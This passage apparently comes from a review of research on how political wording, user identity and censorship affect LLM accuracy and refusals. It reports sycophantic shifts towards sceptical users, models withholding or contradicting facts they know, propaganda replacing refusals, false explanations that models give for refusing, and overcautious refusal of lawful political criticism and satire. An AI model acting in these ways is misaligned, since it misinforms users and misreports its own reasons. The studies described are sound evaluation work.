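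| Non-factual replies | Neutral prompt | Distorted version requested | Increase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% | 69.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% | 74.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% | 65.3 |

The rates of 81% to 97% mostly measure whether a model does what the user asks, although Ortu and colleagues call this a systemic robustness failure. They are little evidence of what the model would say to someone who wanted the facts. Because both sets of prompts covered the same events and formats, at least 73% of Grok 3 mini's replies must have changed from factual to non-factual. In those cases the model had given the accepted account when the prompt was neutral, so it evidently had the information and wrote something else because the user asked for it.

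The scoring can also penalise a model for following instructions. To pass, a reply had to reject the distorted version and end up favouring the accepted account, even when the prompt asked for debate arguments. A model that can state the history accurately therefore fails if it writes a persuasive nationalist speech as instructed, just like a model that treats propaganda as fact.

A good reply to this argument is that some of the prompts read as though the user sincerely believes the distorted version and wants help to "expose the truth". A model that complies misinforms the user, much as GPT-4o did when it accepted false premises about party positions. Even if the user knows better, the people who later read the article may not. Refusing such requests may be good policy, but a high compliance rate doesn't show that the model has its facts wrong.

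Whether a one-sided text counts as a factual error depends partly on its format. Most people would recognise a one-sided commemorative speech as a performance, but a fact check that confirms a false claim is an error whatever the user hoped to hear. Researchers could also ask the model afterwards, in neutral words, whether the text it wrote is accurate. If its answer points out the distortions, the model was complying with the request, but if the answer defends them, the request has affected what the model presents as fact.

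Even the neutral results include some compliance. One neutral format, which asks for arguments for and against a disputed claim, was among the four with the most non-factual replies, along with social media posts, museum labels and commemorative speeches. Fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters had the fewest. A model presumably knows the same facts about a massacre whether it is writing a textbook or a museum label, so much of this variation must come from the task. A label of 80 to 100 words has little room for detail, and speeches have their own conventions.

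Outright falsehood was rare with neutral prompts. The judges rated how badly each non-factual reply had gone wrong. Only 0.8% of the ratings for GPT-4.1 mini and 4.2% for Mistral 7B meant that the reply presented the distorted version as true, which is roughly 0.1% and 1.3% of all their replies. More often, the models left out or softened the worst facts, as when a text describes a genocide as population displacement. This accounted for 54.5% of the ratings for GPT-4.1 mini. For Grok 3 mini, false balance between the two accounts was more common, at 44.7%. These severity ratings are fairly rough, since the three judges gave exactly the same score only 59% of the time.

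Softened accounts can seriously mislead people, especially those who don't know what is missing. They are a better reason to worry about these models' accuracy than the 81% to 97% figures, because in these cases the user had asked for an accurate account.

### Shifts of stance and shifts of fact

Loaded words can also change a model's opinions without changing what it says about the facts. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten political subjects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One pair of statements concerned British military aid, either to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The models rated their agreement on a five-point scale or answered a similar question in up to 50 words, and three of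 the models also scored the written answers.

Changing the wording switched a model's side on the issue in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The researchers call this ideological mimicry because the answers moved towards the politics the wording suggested. They found a similar shift when users stated their own ideology.

Whether Britain should send weapons is a normative question, so neither answer is a factual error, and the study has no answer key. A model could change its answer about the weapons and still give the same account of who invaded whom. It might also disagree with the statement it has to rate only because of the phrase "special military operation", not because of the aid.

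The study also varied the premises, and here stance and fact are harder to separate. One statement was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, and another was that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers. Both are empirical claims, and both could be true. But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues score agreement with the tax statement as support for immigration and agreement with the wage statement as opposition. A model that strongly agreed with both would get 5 on one and 1 on the other, the largest possible shift of stance, without contradicting itself.

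The researchers found that the open models agreed with both sides' statements in about 20% of the combinations of subject and country on average, and that these cases produced 38% of the measured premise effect. Most of the remaining effect came from cases where models agreed with one side's claims and rejected the other's. That could reflect a fixed political lean or a good knowledge of the evidence, and either way the premise has not changed the model's view.

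The written version used loaded questions, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" The effects were mostly larger than on the agreement scale, ranging from 0.70 points for GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 for Mistral Large. If a reply explains how immigration lowers wages but doesn't mention that economists disagree about whether it does, it relies on a doubtful premise. Some of these replies probably contain factual errors, but counting them would require an answer key for every premise.

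Researchers could separate the two kinds of shift by also using both wordings in a question with a known answer, such as how many "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" live in the United States according to a particular official estimate. If the number stays the same while the policy answer changes, the wording has affected only the model's stance.

Changing the supposed author of a text can have a similar effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts on social and political subjects. DeepSeek's reasoning model rated its agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese author should follow the One-China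 principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. These ratings also measure agreement with a political position, so they can't show whether the model would misstate a fact about Taiwan.

### Older and newer models

The results scored against an answer key come from models that were small or old by late 2026. The questions about German parties were tested on GPT-4o and two much smaller models, all from 2024. Jakob and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Ortu and colleagues deliberately chose medium-sized ones from the same period.

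Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included three closed models from 2026, with reasoning turned off: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the agreement scale, loaded words reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open models' average of 24.0%. Such reversals were rare in the other two closed models, occurring in no more than 0.9% of pairs. Newer models can therefore still be very sensitive to loaded wording when they express opinions. Their factual answers might be steadier, but finding out would require a test like Jakob and colleagues', with claims the models can check.

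## Cues about who is asking

Researchers can also keep the question free of loaded words and change only what the model can infer about the person asking. For example, one user might say she is a retired oil worker and another might say she is a climate activist, and both then ask whether climate change makes extreme weather more frequent. Unlike in the persona experiments, nobody tells the model to play a part, so both users should get the same facts.

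If a question has one correct yes-or-no answer, a difference in how often a model answers "yes" to two groups means it is more accurate for one of them. Suppose it answers "yes" to 70% of older users and 60% of younger ones. One group gets the correct answer 10 percentage points more often, but finding out which requires an answer key. Equal rates are even less informative, because a model that answers "yes" to 70% of both groups could be right 70% of the time or 30%.

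### Real conversations as a cue

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations to signal who was asking. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, a dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. They placed each conversation before each of 132 yes-or-no questions on politically charged subjects, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. This gave about a million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

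One question was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. "Yes" counted as the liberal answer and "no" as the conservative one. ChatGPT proposed these labels, and a researcher checked them.

Both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and to Hispanic users than to white ones. They gave more conservative answers to older users than to younger ones, and to Black users than to white ones. The shifts were small, and those for gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 at most in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a liberal answer). A shift of 0.1 would raise the share of liberal answers from 50% to 52.5%, or from 90% to 90.9%.

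The cause of the shifts is unclear. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so tailoring answers to a stereotypical Black American would have moved them the other way. But most of the Black participants in PRISM are from Africa. The dataset's creators also asked many participants to discuss their values or something controversial, so the shifts could reflect what people said as well as how they said it.

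Kearney and colleagues state that they tested consistency, not correctness, and their coding can't be used to measure accuracy. The liberal answer is right about extreme weather, but other questions, such as whether school vouchers improve student performance, are much harder to answer with "yes" or "no". If the liberal answer were right on 80 of the 132 questions and the conservative answer on the other 52, a shift of 2 points towards liberal answers on every question would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the gains and losses would mostly cancel out.

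*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used this kind of design to measure accuracy, truthfulness and refusals for users who differed in English proficiency, education and country of origin. Three models did worse for users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. These traits are not political identities, but a political version would need only different user descriptions and suitable questions.

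### Consistent answers and correct answers

For the ConsistencyAI benchmark, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, compared lists of facts. They invented no users themselves but drew 100 from a set of synthetic Americans, each with an age, a sex, a personality and a job. Each user introduced themselves to 19 models and asked for five facts, with sources, on each of 15 topics. Software converted every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists for each pair of users:

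$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Two replies with the same meaning should score close to 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.91 for Grok-3.

The job market was the least consistent topic, at 0.79, followed by vaccines at 0.85. The other 13 topics, including abortion, were all between 0.86 and 0.90. The job market may have scored low because the users had described their jobs. If a model gives a nurse facts about hospital vacancies and a builder facts about construction, the two lists will differ, but both may be accurate and useful.

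Banyas and colleagues scored models on how consistent their facts were across users, but did not check whether the facts were true. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, told one user that workers aged 55–64 hold the largest share of American jobs, which is false. If it had told all 100 users the same thing, it would have been perfectly consistent on that point. A model that gave each user a different set of five true facts would score worse.

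*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers varied with the political orientation it could infer from the user's earlier statements, but the researchers did not fact-check the answers either.

### Users who doubt the science

A model might respond to a doubtful user with false balance, presenting settled science as one view among several. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested for this in three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others repeated a common myth that the model should correct. Cheon added remarks that made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

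A language model graded the replies for false balance and for how faithfully they presented the scientific consensus. On climate change, the replies scored near the bottom of the scale for false balance and near the top for fidelity, whatever the user's attitude. These grades are the study's closest measure of accuracy, and by that measure the replies lost almost none.

Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, which can reveal smaller changes. On climate change, the rate of such phrases in Llama's replies nearly tripled, from 0.066 for a neutral user to 0.185 for a strong sceptic. The rate rose by 0.054 for Qwen and hardly changed for Mistral. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's replies and rated the reply to the strong sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

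Llama's replies were already close to the top of the fidelity scale, so this doesn't mean that scepticism made it more accurate. A sceptical remark also gives a model something to rebut, so it may mention the consensus more often just because the remark raised the subject.

When Llama corrected vaccine myths, it used fewer consensus phrases for sceptics than for neutral users, although this doesn't necessarily mean it accepted the myths. In conversations about climate change that grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama asserted established facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. These conversations covered few questions, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

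Mistral may have stayed steady because it barely registered the user's scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen but at best 72% right for Mistral. However, the margins of error imply only about 50 examples per model, and Mistral did react in the longer conversations.

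Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six newer systems. Scripted users revealed their views on a subject over seven messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. To check that the systems could adapt to users, the study included pineapple on pizza as a subject, and all six moved towards the user's taste. On climate change, two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus that warming is human-caused and serious. The table gives the average scores of answers that took a position.

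| | User revealed nothing | User strongly sceptical | User strongly accepts the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four systems gave sceptics essentially the same answer as everyone else. Gemma also scored high with sceptics, but it took a position in only 52–58% of its answers to them, compared with at least 96% for other users.

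Grok moved towards the sceptics. Most of its answers to them accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, which is partly a matter of judgement. But in 22–31% of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated, which is a factual error. Oddly, Grok also scored lower with users who strongly accepted the evidence than with users who had revealed nothing. The real drop may be larger than the table shows, because the first column counts only first answers, while the other two include answers given after Grok was pressed, which moved it towards the consensus.

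### Opinions, profiles and memories

Users can state an opinion, for example in a sceptical remark, or only hint at one by naming their party. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how both cues affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, in 13 models. Models that were easily swayed by users' opinions were not necessarily swayed by their identities, and vice versa. The test used policy dilemmas with no correct answers, but factual tests also need to separate the two cues.

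A user's stated opinion can reduce a model's accuracy. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models answered law and philosophy exam questions less accurately when the user stated a wrong answer. Personal information about the user had much less effect. It did not significantly change how often eight of nine models in philosophy and seven of nine in law agreed with the wrong answer.

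*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a clearer effect of personal information. A matched user profile placed just before the test question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. When a long conversation separated the two, the increase was 2.4 to 3.5 points. Tests that put a description of the user right before the question may therefore overstate how much the description matters in long chats.

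Some chatbots store notes about users and reuse them in later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how these notes affect which sources models cite. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the ten search results stayed the same and only the note about the user changed. Each set of results included one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

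One note described a user who distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers that cited the misleading article by 6.3 points. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate rose from 24% to 54%. The other five models' rates rose by an average of 1.6 points, and the three OpenAI models never cited the article. Notes that called the user a Republican or a Democrat had no detectable effect on these citations.

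Hagar measured citations, not the accuracy of the answers, and an answer can cite a false article to refute it. The result for Opus 5.5 still shows that a recent model can lead some users to misleading material much more often than it leads others who ask the same question.

### What the unknown asker wants

Most of these comparisons need a baseline, usually the model's answer to a user who has revealed nothing. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that this baseline may not be neutral. Their models' survey answers moved far to the right when users described themselves as conservative Republicans, but much less to the left when users described themselves as progressive Democrats. For the progressive Democrats, the share of questions with answers closer to Democrats' rose only from 70–77% to 85–93%. The models may already have been answering as if the unknown user leaned left, although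 they also had less room to move in that direction.

Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked each model to predict which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker had revealed nothing, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The share rose to 87% when the asker was a progressive Democrat and fell to 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar professional, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

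A model's account of what the asker wants may not show how it chose its answer. Models would also name the Democratic answer most of the time if they simply assumed that an unknown asker wanted the answer they would give anyway. When they rated the unknown asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they pictured a clearly left-leaning asker.

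The survey questions are about opinions, so a model can tailor its answers to please the asker without getting a fact wrong. But the same tendency could distort factual tests. A researcher who sets a quiz presumably wants the correct answer, so a model may be more accurate when a question looks like part of a quiz than when it comes from an ordinary user. Grok's climate scores fit this explanation, since they were highest when the question came without any earlier conversation. If other models behave the same way, tests made up of bare questions will overstate the models' accuracy in everyday use.

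A factual version of Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment would use questions with an answer key. The asker would reveal nothing, a progressive identity, a conservative identity or, as a control, an irrelevant detail. Hagar's control, a note that the user kept a houseplant, had no detectable effect. In a separate conversation, researchers would ask the model to predict which answer each asker wants, so that this question doesn't influence its factual answers. They could then check whether the model makes more errors when the predicted answer is wrong.

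The questions would also have to include facts unwelcome to each side. In the United States, doubts about climate change and evolution are more common on the right, so a model that agrees with a progressive user on those subjects would rarely mislead that user. A balanced test could add facts that many progressives might resist, such as that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal.

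Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when users reveal nothing about their politics, and shifts 10 percentage points towards whatever answer the user's side prefers when they do.

| | Progressive user | Conservative user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts unwelcome to conservatives | 90% right | 70% right |
| Facts unwelcome to progressives | 70% right | 90% right |
| Both kinds in equal numbers | 80% right | 80% right |

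The model makes more mistakes for each side on the facts that side is least inclined to accept. If a test included only the facts conservatives are least inclined to accept, the model would appear to misinform conservatives and serve progressives well. The problem would not show up if the test reported only the combined score.

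## Refusals and evasive answers

Most tests so far have scored the answers models gave, not their refusals or evasions. The best-documented refusals concern Chinese politics, because Chinese law requires companies to restrict what their models write about it. Rules in force since August 2023 ban content such as incitement to subversion or material that undermines national unity, and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service to the public.

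### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models about 145 people, organisations, laws and events. Every question had the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu" and asked for facts, not opinions. The subjects came from lists of events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

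A short reply with a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" counted as a refusal. A reply counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer, which for Gao Yu were that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. The first four models are from Chinese developers.

| | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of answers (estimate) |
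| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

Two versions of Llama 2 refused 1–3% of the time. Pan and Xu left both out of the accuracy analysis because the models sometimes answered in English.

Pan and Xu's analysis of inaccuracy includes all 145 questions for every model, so it apparently counts refusals as not inaccurate. The last column estimates how often each model was inaccurate when it answered, by dividing the published rate by the share of questions answered. BaiChuan looks about as accurate as GPT-4 in the published figures, but on this estimate its answers were completely wrong about twice as often. Small differences between models mean little, because the accuracy labels matched human judgements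 only 83% of the time.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some avoided the main point. For example, an answer about internet censorship praised lawful management of the internet but left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Others were made up, as when one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

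The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, partly because refusals are short. Pan and Xu report that these models' answers were still shorter on average when refusals were excluded, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o, which averaged about 980 characters. DeepSeek (about 405) and ChatGLM (447) both wrote more than GPT-4 (about 386).

Comparing answers from the same model is more informative. Pan and Xu classed 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive because the government either allows public discussion of the subject or publicises its own account of it. The subjects include Mao Zedong, China's charity law and George Orwell's novel *1984*. DeepSeek's answers to these 30 questions averaged about 590 characters, and its answers to the full set were 31% shorter. The difference was 20% for BaiChuan and 23% for Ernie Bot, but only 2% for ChatGLM and between 1% and 12% for the American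 models.

The Chinese models refused less sensitive questions far less often, at rates much closer to those of the American models. Pan and Xu conclude that weaker technology or different customer preferences can't fully explain the refusals, since both should affect harmless questions too.

This control has a weakness because the less sensitive subjects are often more famous. Any model's training data will contain more text about Mao than about a 2011 protest over lead poisoning in one county. The phrases that marked a refusal also included "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information could be counted as refusing. A better control would use events that are not politically sensitive but are just as obscure as the sensitive ones.

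### Chinese and English prompts

The refusals could come from deliberate restriction or from the training text. Decades of censorship have removed many accounts of protests from the Chinese-language internet, so a model trained mainly on Chinese text may have little information about them. English text doesn't have this gap, so if the training text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English.

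All the models that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Deliberate restriction could explain this, since a developer that must stop a model from discussing a subject has reason to do so in every language.

The comparison between languages can't settle whether refusals come from deliberate restriction or from gaps in the training text. A developer might teach a model to refuse using mainly Chinese examples, which would make deliberate restriction stronger in Chinese too. Models can also transfer facts from one language to another, which would hide a gap in the Chinese text. A model trained on little text about a subject would be more likely to give a vague or wrong answer than a polite refusal, so accuracy in the two languages would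 be a better test of the training-text explanation than refusals are.

ChatGLM, which refused only 10% of the questions, is based on a version from before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu call this timing suggestive, but note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

Tests of American models provide separate evidence that training text matters. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), in *Fortune*, describes a *Nature* study that found Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset. After further training on 6,400 state-scripted news items, a Llama 2 model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o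 and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The study makes it likely that training text affects what models write about China, even when the developer has no duty to restrict them. However, it doesn't measure refusals, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

### Newer models

Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023, and the fourth, DeepSeek, from early 2025. None is close to current.

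In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the name of the government. In English, four commercial Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about a fictional place. The corresponding rates for four American models were 23%, 0% and 0.3%.

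The four Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anything, and misunderstanding doesn't fully explain these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to label the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four labelled every request and correctly recognised political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time.

These were requests for help, so they don't show whether the models would state the facts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tests this more directly with 32 questions about subjects sensitive in China, each paired with a similar question about another country. For instance, the Tiananmen killings are paired with the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four censored the Chinese subjects over 20 percentage points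 more often than the paired ones. Three were Chinese and the fourth was Amazon's Nova. The difference was at most 10 points for 29 models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models tested.

An earlier version with eight questions gave very different results. The gap for Kimi K2 fell from 88 points to 9 when Frank used all 32 questions. With eight questions, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

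### Requests for criticism and satire

Models can also avoid political subjects that no law requires their developers to restrict. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies in March 2026 and published its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, that July.

Each model got the same seven requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

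| Requests | Type | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a protest flyer; write a satirical limerick | Criticism and satire | 14% | 34% |
| Has the leader done a good job? Are there good reasons to protest? Should I support the leader? | Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence; write a limerick about violence | Violent content | 94% | 92% |

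The seven requests measure a model's willingness to help with political speech. None is purely factual, although whether a president has done a good job depends partly on facts. The test therefore can't show that models are less accurate about Saudi Arabia than about Chile.

The board also defined refusals more broadly than Pan and Xu did. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model gave roughly equal reasons on both sides of an opinion question without a final "yes" or "no", or if it wrote a flattering or neutral limerick when the limerick should have been satirical. Pan and Xu's search for apologies would have missed most of these replies. The broad definition makes sense for the limericks, but a balanced reply to a normative question isn't a failure to state the facts.

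The overall rates of 14% and 34% combine very different results from individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests for criticism or satire in permissive places and 59% in restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick's rates were 0% and 30%, GPT-5.2's were nearly equal at 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The report is inconsistent about Gemini 3 Flash, stating that it never refused these requests but also that it refused 25% of those about Taiwan.

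Local law can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan permits such criticism, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other places that permit such criticism. The models may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

Some refusals contained factual errors about the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would be wrong about why the request failed, and a count of refusals wouldn't record this error.

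### Answers that replace refusals

A model can stop refusing without becoming more accurate. Frank had people review 128 replies from four small open models (32 each) to politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. A reply could fall into more than one category.

| | Refused | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Wrong facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 12% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
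| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 34% | 9% | 59% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 3% | 94% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0% | 78% | 41% | 34% |

GLM-4-9B was the only one of the four models that refused to answer, so it ranks worst by refusals alone, but it was by far the most accurate. The other three gave accurate answers at most about a third of the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave evasive answers, so these aren't unique to models from Chinese developers.

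Frank also compared successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen on 16 prompts in Chinese. An AI judge rated how closely each answer followed the Chinese Communist Party's account, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). Qwen2.5-7B refused one prompt and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3-8B refused four and averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models refused none and averaged 5.00. On the parallel questions about other countries, every model averaged about 1.

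Four models from one company are a small sample, and the refusals rose before they fell. But a larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shift. Its data were 21,708 replies from nine open models that can read images. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell and answers that advanced the Chinese government's account became more common. The newer models were also slightly larger, so size might explain part of the change.

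Yang and colleagues argue that this shift is worse for users because a refusal at least shows them that something is missing, so they can look elsewhere, while a fluent answer does not. Deflection, such as pointing the user to official channels, can be similarly hard to notice. In Liu and colleagues' test, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would have understated how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

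### What AI judges count as evasion

When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually have another model identify the evasive ones. Frank checked how well this works on 96 answers, many from models Frank had altered for a different experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 43 of the answers evasive, but a human reader agreed on only 14. The human considered about half of the other 29 partly factual, and most of the rest either generic filler or accurate.

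The human labelled about 15 answers evasive, and Gemini missed almost none of them. But Gemini also labelled as evasive about 29 of the 81 answers (36%) that the human did not consider evasive. At that rate, it would label many answers evasive even in a set that contained no evasion. Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat better, labelling 32% of the answers evasive, compared with 16% for the human and 45% for Gemini.

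The same Gemini model produced the Qwen scores above, so their exact values are doubtful. It is somewhat reassuring that Gemini rated the answers about other countries neutral, and that human readers independently found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. But a judge that misclassifies incomplete answers as evasive will be least reliable where a model knows little about a sensitive subject.

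Human labels aren't perfect either. In the review of 128 Chinese replies, two readers agreed perfectly about refusals but only modestly about evasion (0.40, where 1 is perfect). Yang and colleagues used two AI judges to score every reply and compared their scores with those of three human experts on 200 replies. The judges matched the human majority 89.2% of the time. Chinese models took the government's line more often than the others by both judges' scores, but the difference was 1.6 times as often by one judge's scores and 3.2 times as often by the other's.

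### Missing and withheld knowledge

A model could give a vague answer about a massacre because its training data contained little about the event or because it was trained not to describe it. Pan and Xu acknowledge that the completely inaccurate answers in their study could have either cause. A 2023 model's description of Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist could be a trained evasion or an ordinary fabrication by a model with almost nothing about him in its training data.

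Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help show whether it lacks a fact or knows it but doesn't state it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, ten times each. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, which indicates that they knew the facts. When asked to check their own false answers, they also usually labelled them as false.

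Repetition works best with open questions. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

A model is unlikely to guess that protesters in Tiananmen Square built a statue called the Goddess of Democracy, so a model that mentions the statue even once without a hint has probably learned about it.

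Changing the language of a question can also show that a model has information it withholds. In Frank's tests, GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but when asked in Chinese, it refused some of those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. A model that never gives the right answer is harder to classify, because it may lack the knowledge or withhold it every time.

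Casademunt and colleagues first recorded whether each reply was a refusal. For the other replies, they recorded whether the model mentioned, left out or contradicted each fact in the answer key. The answer key is limited because its facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, although a second model checked them. They also chose questions that Qwen3 often got wrong, so their error rates don't apply to questions about Chinese politics in general.

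A study could combine this method with the evidence about what the model knows:

| Reply | If the knowledge is missing | If the model withholds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | No answer, but honest | No answer, and a false statement about itself |
| Refusal | No answer | No answer, recorded as withheld |
| Key fact left out | Incomplete | Incomplete, recorded as evasive |
| Key fact contradicted | Wrong | Wrong, recorded as contrary to what the model knows |

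Both columns should count equally in the accuracy over all questions, since the user doesn't get the fact either way. The extra labels help identify the cause and how to fix it. More training text could help a model that lacks the knowledge, but a model that withholds it needs different instructions or training.

Some withholding also happens outside the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Ernie Bot's app suggest a change of topic and erase the conversation. A researcher who queries the model directly could get a correct answer that users of the app never see.

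## Confidence, hedging and calibration

A model that answers a charged question can still mislead the user about how far to trust the answer, by stating an uncertain answer too confidently or hedging a well-supported one too heavily. Researchers usually test for this by asking the model how likely its answers are to be right, then comparing those probabilities with how often they are right.

### Scoring stated confidence

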